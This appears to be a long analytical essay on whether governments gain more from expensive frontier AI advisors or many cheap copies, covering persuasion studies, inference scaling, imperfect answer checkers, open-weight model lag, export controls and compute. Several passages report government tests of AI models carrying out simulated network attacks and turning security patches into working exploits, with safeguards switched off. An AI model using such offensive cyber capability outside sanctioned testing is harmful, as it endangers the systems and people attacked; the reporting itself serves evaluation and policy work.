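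The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more, almost twice as far. The margin of error on the difference runs from 4.3 to 7.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations for charity. But Maier and colleagues' chatbots had no effect on donations, perhaps because they were advising people on a decision and not trying to raise money.

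Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would help much with manipulating people, comparing the task to talking a dog out of a bone. AI Impacts argues that parts of the brain seem to behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing in less than a second, so a persuader couldn't simulate a person exactly and test thousands of arguments on the copy. It might have to rely on general rules about people, as human persuaders do. Even if persuasion has a limit, results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that professional canvassers had not reached it, at least in writing.

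The conversations took place in text, which removed a canvasser's voice, face and physical presence. Fundraisers also aren't necessarily the best people to persuade a finance minister, who has advisors of her own and good reasons to distrust a foreign government. Most importantly, a person who changes an opinion or gives to charity hasn't clearly acted against their own interests. The study weakens the general claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and argues that events have already disproved their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

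Even a large advantage over canvassers may not decide an election. Suppose two parties try to persuade the same tenth of the voters, one with AI and the other with canvassers, and each has the effect measured in the study. The party with AI gains a net 5.9 points among those voters, or about 0.6 points across the whole electorate. The effect on votes would probably be smaller than the effect on attitudes, though it could still decide a very close race. If both parties use the same AI, their efforts roughly cancel out. If one party's model moves attitudes by 13.8 points and the other's by 12.8, the first party gains a net of only 0.1 points across the electorate, which the other could offset by reaching slightly more voters.

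In this example, AI's advantage over people is about six times the better model's advantage over the ordinary one. The one-point difference between the models is invented, but the example shows why there can be a strong case for cheap AI even when AI beats human experts by a wide margin. The party would get most of the benefit by replacing its canvassers with any competent model and running enough copies to talk to everybody.

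### How a ceiling favours cheap advisors

A ceiling matters to a buyer only if the cheap advisor is close to it. Suppose an advisor's quality cannot exceed 100 and adds directly to a government's strength. If an expensive advisor scores 99 and a cheap one scores 90, the expensive one gives its user a 10% advantage. When one copy of each competes, the ratio form from earlier gives the side with the better advisor a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 62% if it is 5, and 87% if it is 20.

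If the cheap advisor improves to 98, the last figure falls to 55%. The expensive advisor can't restore its lead, because it has only one more point to gain. In a game like tic-tac-toe, both would eventually play perfectly and differ only in price.

The ceiling also makes extra copies more valuable relative to quality. When one advisor was twice as good as another and cost 20 times as much, 20 cheap copies matched it if the exponent for the value of copies, a, was about 0.23. With only a 10% difference in quality, they match it at about 0.03. If the better advisor costs 4,000 times as much, as in the example of the two governments, the same 10% difference gives a threshold of about 0.01, so the cheap side can have the advantage even if extra copies help very little.

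If the cheap advisor scored 9 and the expensive one 18, the ceiling of 100 would be too far away to matter, and the expensive advisor would be twice as good. We can't tell from the contests between models which case applies to governments. The narrower gaps between competent models are consistent with a nearby ceiling, but those models also waste opportunities, which suggests they still have plenty of room to improve.

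The ceiling probably differs between decisions in the same government. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises concentrating on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", where effort improves forecasts most. A cheap system can estimate next week's customs revenue from last year's, and no system can predict who will govern a rival state in 30 years. An expensive advisor is more likely to be worth its price on questions in between, such as how a rival's cabinet will respond to a sanctions threat over the next few months.

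### Opponents who adapt

A limit on accuracy doesn't always limit the value of being more accurate than a rival. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is even a capability that an AI could have on its own. Success in business requires an edge over competitors, and an AI has no edge over competitors who use the same one.

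Cotra compares competition between companies using AI to a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. As AI becomes useful for running companies, every company adopts it and the standard for success rises. People might then be unable to compete without AI advice, and might remain chief executives only on paper while their systems make all the decisions. Narayanan agrees that companies are heading towards dependence on AI, but he expects the change to take decades and compares it to the adoption of the internet.

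If all competitors use the same AI, it gives none of them an edge, so a company or government that wants one needs something its rivals don't have, such as a better model, better data, more money or friendlier neighbours. Whether a better model is worth buying depends on the value of a small lead, which can be surprisingly large even where predictions are poor.

A small advantage in forecasting can still be profitable over many decisions. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a rival who thinks the chance is 50% offers even odds. Someone who knows the true figure makes an average profit of $20 on a $100 bet. If the rival improves its estimate to 58% and adjusts its odds to match, the average profit falls to about $3.45. The two forecasters' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, now differ by only 0.0004, which would be almost impossible to detect on a test. Yet over 1,000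 independent bets like this, the better forecaster would have about a 90% chance of finishing ahead. A government that signs thousands of oil contracts is in a similar position, so a slightly better advisor could pay for itself even if none of its predictions were impressive.

In a military contest, a small lead can matter even if the contest happens only once. Commenters under Barak and Edelman's essay noted that an army able to forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy could have a major advantage, even if neither could forecast it a month ahead. Similarly, a pinball player who can predict five bounces might consistently beat one who can predict four. A thousandfold improvement that lengthens a forecast only slightly could therefore be worth paying for, as long as the rival can't afford it too.

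An opponent who adapts can also make superior skill useless. A goalkeeper who learns that a striker shoots left 60% of the time can dive left every time and guess correctly 60% of the time. If the striker notices and starts flipping a coin to choose sides, even the most intelligent goalkeeper can't guess correctly more than half the time. Governments can likewise randomize the routes of submarine patrols or the timing of inspections, and a cheap advisor could recommend that they do so.

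Governments can't protect their most important decisions by choosing at random. A state that chose its allies with a coin would end up with some very bad ones, and a negotiator who made random offers would lose money on many of them. A government has to base these decisions on its real interests, so a rival with a better advisor can learn those interests and plan around them.

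## Whether more spending on a cheap model can match a better one

A government that can't get a better advisor can still spend more on running the one it has. The contests between models didn't test this option. Extra inference makes up for a weaker model on some tasks and barely helps on others. How much it helps depends largely on whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one before acting on it.

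### Ways to buy a better answer

The simplest way to spend more on a cheap model is to let it reason for longer. With a larger token budget, it can work through more steps, run programs, notice a mistake and start again. A buyer can also pay for many separate attempts at the same problem and keep the best, or have several models review each other's drafts or answer separately and vote.

Voting can make a model less accurate on the questions it finds hard. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 21 independent answers is right about 83% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 17% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, list this among the known limits of voting, along with its poor fit for tasks that don't have a fixed set of answers.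 Negotiation planning is one such task, because twenty plans will rarely be similar enough to count as votes for the same one.

### Twenty cheap tries against one expensive one

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a cheap model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and a better model has a 50% chance but costs 20 times as much. For the price of one try with the better model, a government can make 20 tries with the cheap one, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If a perfect checker picks out the right answer, the cheap model is the better buy. If nobody can check, the government has to choose one of the 20 answers blindly, and its chance of choosing a right one is still 5%.

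If the better model succeeds with probability P and the cheap one succeeds with probability p on each try, the cheap one needs ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) tries to match it. In this example, P is 50% and p is 5%, so it needs 14 tries. It would need 45 if P were 90%, and 69 if P stayed at 50% but p were only 1%.

A price ratio of 20 to 1 is realistic. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, gives a price of $1.15 per million output tokens for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of nearly 22 to 1. If both models used the same number of tokens per try, the money for one try with Opus would pay for 21 with MiniMax, and a 5% chance of success per try would become a 66% chance of at least one success. If MiniMax needed three times as many tokens, the same money would pay for only seven tries, and the chance would be 30%.

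The number of tokens is also hard to predict. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) describes a study of eight leading models in which an agent's token use on the same programming task varied up to 30-fold between runs. Most of the cost came from text that the agent sent back to the model at every step, so output prices account for only part of the bill.

The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the cheap model. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 20 tries now succeed only 44% of the time, less often than one try with the better model, and more tries can't raise that past 50%.

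Mathematics provides some evidence of such a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The results ruled out the possibility that GPT-5 would solve many more problems with 100 more attempts. Epoch AI then pooled these runs with runs of several other models and estimated that the share of problems solved by at least one model would still level off below 70%. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, later scored 87% on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had revised the problems in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

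### Checkers that make mistakes

Few checkers are perfect. Suppose a government keeps asking the cheap model until a checker approves an answer, and the checker approves every right answer but also some wrong ones. If each try has a 5% chance of being right, the results are as follows.

| Wrong answers the checker approves | Ends with a right answer, 20 tries | Ends with a wrong answer, 20 tries | Ends with a right answer, unlimited tries |
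|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 11% | 84% |
| 10% | 33% | 63% | 34% |
| 30% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| All (no checker) | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Even if a checker catches nine in ten of the cheap model's wrong answers, the wrong answers it approves outnumber the right ones, because most of the model's answers are wrong. Unlimited spending raises the success rate only from 33% to 34%. To match the better model's 50% with 20 tries, the cheap model needs a checker that approves no more than about 3% of wrong answers.

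Stroebl and colleagues found this kind of limit in practice. They had language models write short programs and used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker. They then ran the approved programs through a larger set of hidden tests to see which really worked. Approved programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. A weak model can't catch up on any budget if the share of its approved answers that are right is lower than a strong model's success rate on a single try. Several models in the study could not match GPT-4o for this reason. The models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on their age.

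A wrong answer can also do more harm than a right one does good. In the table, a government with the 1% checker gets a right answer 59% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right one does good, the government would do better not to ask. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for faulty programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with free computing, and for some weak models it was zero. Easy problems tend to get a right answer early, so a problem that is still unsolved after several tries is probably hard, and an answer that finally passes is more likely to be a wrong one that the checker missed.

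A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking, which checks only the final answer, with marking by hand, and found that extra attempts didn't close the gap between the two. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of these false positives than a general model with 70 billion, so size didn't guarantee sound reasoning. A ministry that checks only an advisor's conclusion might therefore adopt a faulty argument and get the wrong result when it applies that argument to the next case.

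### What larger token budgets have bought

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run some of the broadest experiments on inference spending. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. In one version, models received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other they received only confirmation that the software had saved it.

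The gains from a larger budget varied widely between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points, though this was measured on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, a budget nearly 80 times the usual one also added about 12 points. On HealthBench, which grades replies in health conversations against doctors' criteria, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points.

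Telling the model whether each answer was right helped a great deal on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain depends on somebody being able to pick out the right answer, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in a run was correct.

HealthBench is probably the closest of these tests to strategic advice, because it grades judgment in a conversation, where answers can't be checked by running a program or verifying a proof. Spending more on it produced better answers, but someone had to pick them out from the worse ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split one large budget across ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one scored above the median rose from 50% to 78%. Within a single long attempt, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a minister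 who read only the final version would miss the improvement.

Results are more encouraging for computer attacks, where success is usually obvious. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million tokens to 20 million adds five points, for example, the next five points take another 20 million and the five after that take another 40 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run at that limit cost around $10, so even a small state could afford thousands of them.

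However, as the budget for each run grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises, because more of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A buyer may do better to stop a long run and start again.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested both bigger budgets and better models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by at most 59%. If GPT-4o had gained that much, or about one step, from every tenfold increase, it would have needed roughly 100 million times as many tokens to match Opus. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that spending more on a weaker model quickly becomes impractical when the gap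 between models is wide.

A narrower gap is much easier to close with extra attempts. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the same network attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. At that rate, three attempts with GPT-5.5 would succeed at least once about 66% of the time, slightly more often than one attempt with Mythos Preview. On a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in three of ten attempts. It is unknown how many attempts an older model would need there, or whether any number would be enough.

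A failed attempt in these simulations wastes only tokens. AISI warns that its simulated networks lack security features that real ones have, which makes them easier targets. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the next attempt.

The owner of the better model can also spend more, and often gets more for its money. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from large token budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used these budgets to solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. The natural way to use a cheap model is to split the budget into many short attempts, but this generally helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. If both governments raise their spending tenfold, the gap between them may therefore widen.

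The writer Drew Breunig (quoted in Willison 2026) argues that computer security is becoming a spending contest, in which a defender must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. This is true if both sides use equally good models. But if the attacker's model can find a kind of flaw that the defender's model never finds, the defender can outspend the attacker and still lose.

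### Many long shots and the Erdős problems

Some tasks are so valuable that even a tiny chance of success is worth paying for. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, make this argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which could break widely used codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, and they put the cost of each such long shot at perhaps $1 million.

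They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $500 per thousand, $1 million buys two million attempts, so the AI system would be worth using even if each attempt had only one two-millionth of the human team's chance of success. They call this "scientific strip-mining". Because one success is enough, they think states may find it worthwhile to make enormous numbers of attempts to find a weakness in an enemy's defences or a better weapon.

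Generous and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies only where answers are easy to check. Factoring is ideal because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. The attempts must also differ. Two million algorithms from one model may be variations on a few hundred ideas, and if none of those ideas can work, the search will fail. The researchers admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents would discover, and conclude that the United States has to try it to find out.

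Epoch AI has since run something close to a small version of this experiment. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Software then checks every step, and it is as close to perfect as any checker in use.

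Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The equal budgets make this a fairer test of cheap against expensive than the contests between models were. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol solved nothing, even though it could use about twice as many tokens for its $300 and had a near-perfect checker to show when it had succeeded.

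Astra's two successes against none are unlikely to be luck. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, which solved those two problems in all ten attempts. The other four models made eight attempts in total and failed every time. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, all eight would have failed only about 0.4% of the time. Astra's general lead was small. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it 166 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol, though Astra was further ahead in mathematics.

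The best model, Astra, solved three additional problems in the further attempts, some of which had larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of the three additional problems in two of four attempts and each of the others in one of three, so a single attempt could easily have missed them. But Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, two to five at each, and none succeeded. Astra's average chance of solving those problems was probably below 2% per attempt.

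The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Dividing the total bill by the five problems gives about $44,000 per problem, compared with about $10,000 in the original run. The blogger Zvi made a similar point about Astra's earlier results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He thought $2,000 was a fantastic price, but said buyers also have to count failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model.

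Epoch AI gave the larger budgets only to Astra. Sol might have solved one or two problems with $3,000 for each, but nobody has tested that. Requiring proofs in Lean may also have hidden some successes, since a model can find a proof and then run out of money while translating it. A Lean proof is easy to check but can take a lot of work to write. One earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

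Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI released. AI could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve, but without knowing what OpenAI spent, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

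### Which advice can be tested

Some government tasks resemble the Erdős problems in that proposed answers can be tested. If an advisor claims to have found a flaw in a rival's software, engineers can test the claim on a copy of the software. If it writes a program to plan convoy routes, they can run the program on last year's convoys. Cheap models can do well on such tasks when given many tries. McFadyen and colleagues say that feedback on correctness is most realistic where such tests already exist and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

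A government can't test its options in a one-off diplomatic choice. Suppose a cabinet must decide whether to recognise a breakaway state. It can get recommendations from twenty cheap systems, but it can't try each one to see which leads to war. Even years later, it will know only what followed from the option it chose.

Officials can rehearse a negotiation against a model that plays the other side, but the model is an imperfect check on whether a plan would work. A search through thousands of plans will tend to favor those that exploit the model's mistakes, much as the fake commands did in Diplomacy. The more plans officials try, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one works only against the model.

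Persuasion is somewhere in between. A party can test several messages on samples of voters and use the best one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between two messages, it needs about 1,100 people per message, and for a one-point difference it needs about 39,000. Testing can therefore make up for a cheap model that writes some good messages among many bad ones, but it is much less useful for finding the last small improvement.

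Most advice also varies in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. Suppose the quality of a cheap model's plans follows a bell curve. The best of 20 plans will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the model's average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Suppose a better model's average plan is one standard deviation above the cheap model's average. If ministers could rank plans perfectly, the best of 20 cheap plans would easily beat it. If their ranking has a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the plan they choose from 20 will be just 0.6 standard deviations above the cheap model's average, and even 1,000 plans would not quite be enough to match the better model. To match it with 20 plans, ministers would need a correlation of at least 0.53.

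More spending on a cheap model can make up for its lower capability only where the model sometimes succeeds, failed attempts do little harm, and a cheap test catches nearly all the wrong answers. The choice between models then depends on the ratio of their costs per task. If 21 tries with the cheap model cost as much as one with the better model, the cheap model needs about a 3% chance of success per try to match a better model that succeeds half the time, and about 10% to match one that succeeds nine times in ten. Finding flaws in software often meets these conditions. Choosing an ally meets at most the first, so a government with only cheap models can't get equally good advice on that choice by spending more.

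A government might still buy better judgment separately. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among finished answers could recover much of the performance lost when no perfect checker was available, at least on some benchmarks. A government that can afford the expensive advisor for only a day might therefore have cheap systems write plans beforehand and have the expensive one choose among them. But its choice can only be as good as the best of those plans. If the situation calls for an idea that the cheap systems never produce, the government would do better to ask the expensive advisor to write the plan.

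## How long a lead in advisors lasts and how compute limits its use

A government that relies on the expensive advisor for its best ideas has an advantage only until its rival gets an advisor that is just as good. If the rival is allowed to buy the same system, that can happen the same day. Otherwise the rival has to build its own or wait for an open-weight model of the same quality. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose parameters are private, is therefore a rough measure of how long the advantage lasts.

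### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones and scored 8 points lower. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and the difference in scores at about 7 points.

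Open-weight models today match closed models that are four months old, but today's best closed models may stay ahead for longer than that. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so a developer improving at OpenAI's pace would need about that long to catch up with a model 8 points ahead. Scores for single models are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. But Kimi K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

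AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only computer attacks. On short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

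A government that waits may pay far less. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks five months after Opus came out. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's $0.28.

More recent estimates of the lag are slightly longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These tests differ from AISI's, so the numbers don't show that the lag is growing.

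A model that lags by only a few months can also be much less capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced in July 2026, on 41 real flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model and an average of about 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, making the browser run any code the attacker chooses, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

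The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives another example. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general capability, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

Nobody has measured the lag for strategic advice, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that you can't tell from a single number for the gap which capabilities open-weight models have matched. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A government that wants an AI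 system to search its files and draft reports may therefore lose little by using one of these models, even if it is much worse at planning a negotiation.

### When the level matters and when the gap does

Suppose the length of task that the best AI system can complete doubles every four months, and one government is four months behind another. Today the leader's advisor can do work that takes a person 16 hours, and the rival's can do work that takes eight. In four months, the rival's advisor will handle 16-hour tasks, but the leader's will handle 32-hour tasks. The longest task the rival's advisor can complete will still be half as long as the leader's.

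If the rival's advisor lags the leader's by L months, and the length of task that advisors can do doubles every D months, the leader's advisor can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the rival's can.

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times | 64 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |

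The same lag in months leaves a rival further behind in capability when progress is faster. If the doubling time dropped from seven months to two, a rival that cut its lag from seven months to four would still go from one doubling behind to two.

Only an advisor's absolute ability matters when the difficulty of a job doesn't depend on the other side's advisor. A ministry that wants to check its dams for known software flaws needs an advisor that can find them, and it loses nothing if a neighbour has a better one. The same is true of an attack on a target that isn't improving its defences, because the existence of better models elsewhere doesn't protect it. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

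AISI treats the lag between closed models and downloadable ones as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model with the same abilities. If the lag is four months and a hospital takes six months to install a fix, the hospital is exposed for two months.

The gap between the two sides' advisors matters when the rival also uses one, because equal improvements on both sides cancel out. How much the gap matters depends on how decisive the contest is. An advisor that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as strong.

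A rival can sometimes deal with a lag by stalling. If it can't yet understand a complicated treaty draft, it can postpone the talks for four months and come back with an advisor that can. Stalling helps less in the bargaining itself, because the leader's advisor will have improved too. It doesn't help if the leader has already done something permanent. For example, a state that can break its rival's codes for four months can read four months of secret messages, and the rival can't make those messages secret again by catching up.

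### What makes a lead longer or shorter

Measured lags usually start from the date a developer releases a model, but the developer can use it before then. If a company and its government use a new system for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, their lead over users of open-weight models lasts seven months, though they share it with paying customers for the last four. A developer can also withhold some of a model's abilities when releasing it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

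Governments can create a lag overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and citizens of allied countries. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International users got the more widely used one back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

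A foreign ministry that relied on one of these models would have lost several months of progress in a day. It could have switched to another company's closed model, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Washington could therefore restore access selectively and ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China.

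Earlier export controls covered what a country needs to build and run advanced models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration added controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration withdrew these rules in May, before their main obligations took effect. Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a rival can run and how quickly it can train a replacement, but the rival can still run a model it already has.

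Controls can also encourage the competition they are meant to prevent. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The mere possibility that the United States could deny others the GPS signal in a crisis led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption failed because anyone could copy the software. Open-weight models are just as easy to copy, but training a new frontier model costs far more than writing an encryption program.

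A developer loses exclusive use of a model when someone publishes or steals its parameters. Even without the parameters, a rival can train its own model to imitate the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Distillation may copy some abilities less well than others. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind the American models at attacking software. One possible reason is that closed models usually refuse to help with such attacks, so there are few answers to imitate.

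A leader can also lose ground by pausing. If it stops training new models for two months over safety doubts while a rival four months behind keeps going, the lead shrinks to two months. Whether this matters depends on what the rival would do with a system that the leader thought too dangerous to finish.

Older abilities get cheaper to reproduce whatever the leader does. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million to reproduce in 2026. The cost of training a frontier model, however, has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that this gives it "a floor, not parity". If the length of the tasks models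 can do doubles every four months, last year's model can do tasks an eighth as long as this year's.

### What a country can do with its chips

A rival with exactly the same model as the leader may still be much weaker, because it needs compute to use the model. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power in groups of AI chips, and China had 15%. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index that gives the two countries together about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The totals match, but the split between the two countries may have changed.

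If it has, the United States has five times as much compute as China. A country can use its chips to run more copies of an advisor, to let each copy reason for longer, or to do the research that produces the next model. Each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time.

Suppose one country has 500,000 chips and another has 100,000, and each copy of the advisor takes ten chips. If both keep half their chips for research, the larger country runs 25,000 copies and the smaller runs 5,000. The smaller country could run 10,000 by giving up research, but that is still fewer than half as many as the larger country runs, and its model would soon be out of date.

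In the earlier formula, strength is quality times the number of copies raised to the power a. If both countries' advisors are equal in quality and the larger country runs five times as many copies, its chances are as follows.

| Value of copies (a) | Strength compared with the rival | Chance of winning if r = 1 | Chance of winning if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 54% | 69% |
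| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 69% | 98% |
| 1 | 5 times | 83% | over 99.9% |

When a is 0, the larger country could let its advisor reason five times as long instead of running more copies. That is about 2.3 doublings, so if each doubling adds five percentage points to the chance of a good answer, the gain is only about 12 points. The smaller country can also cancel this advantage by moving chips from routine work to the question for a few days. A shortage of compute therefore harms bulk work and research more than it harms a few important decisions.

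Even a small state can usually afford the compute for its most important decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computing centres that can run open-weight or licensed models for a government's sensitive work cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Competing at the frontier costs much more. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The European Union plans four or five centres of about that size. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with some 550,000.

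Chips are no use without electricity, cooling and people who can run them. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model how a shortage of any of these can stop a country's growth in AI. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a country that bought 500,000 chips but could spare only 300 megawatts could run about 170,000 to 230,000 of them. A rival may also try to make such shortages worse, and Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's drone attacks on data centres.

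Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total compute and the number of frontier models it has, especially in the latest generation. They compare models to fighter aircraft: a fleet of mostly fifth-generation aircraft would fare well against a larger fleet of mostly second-generation ones, but a country also needs enough aircraft to fight with. The comparison supports both the case for the best advisors and the case for the cheapest, and their model includes no estimate of how much extra compute would make up for being a generation behind.

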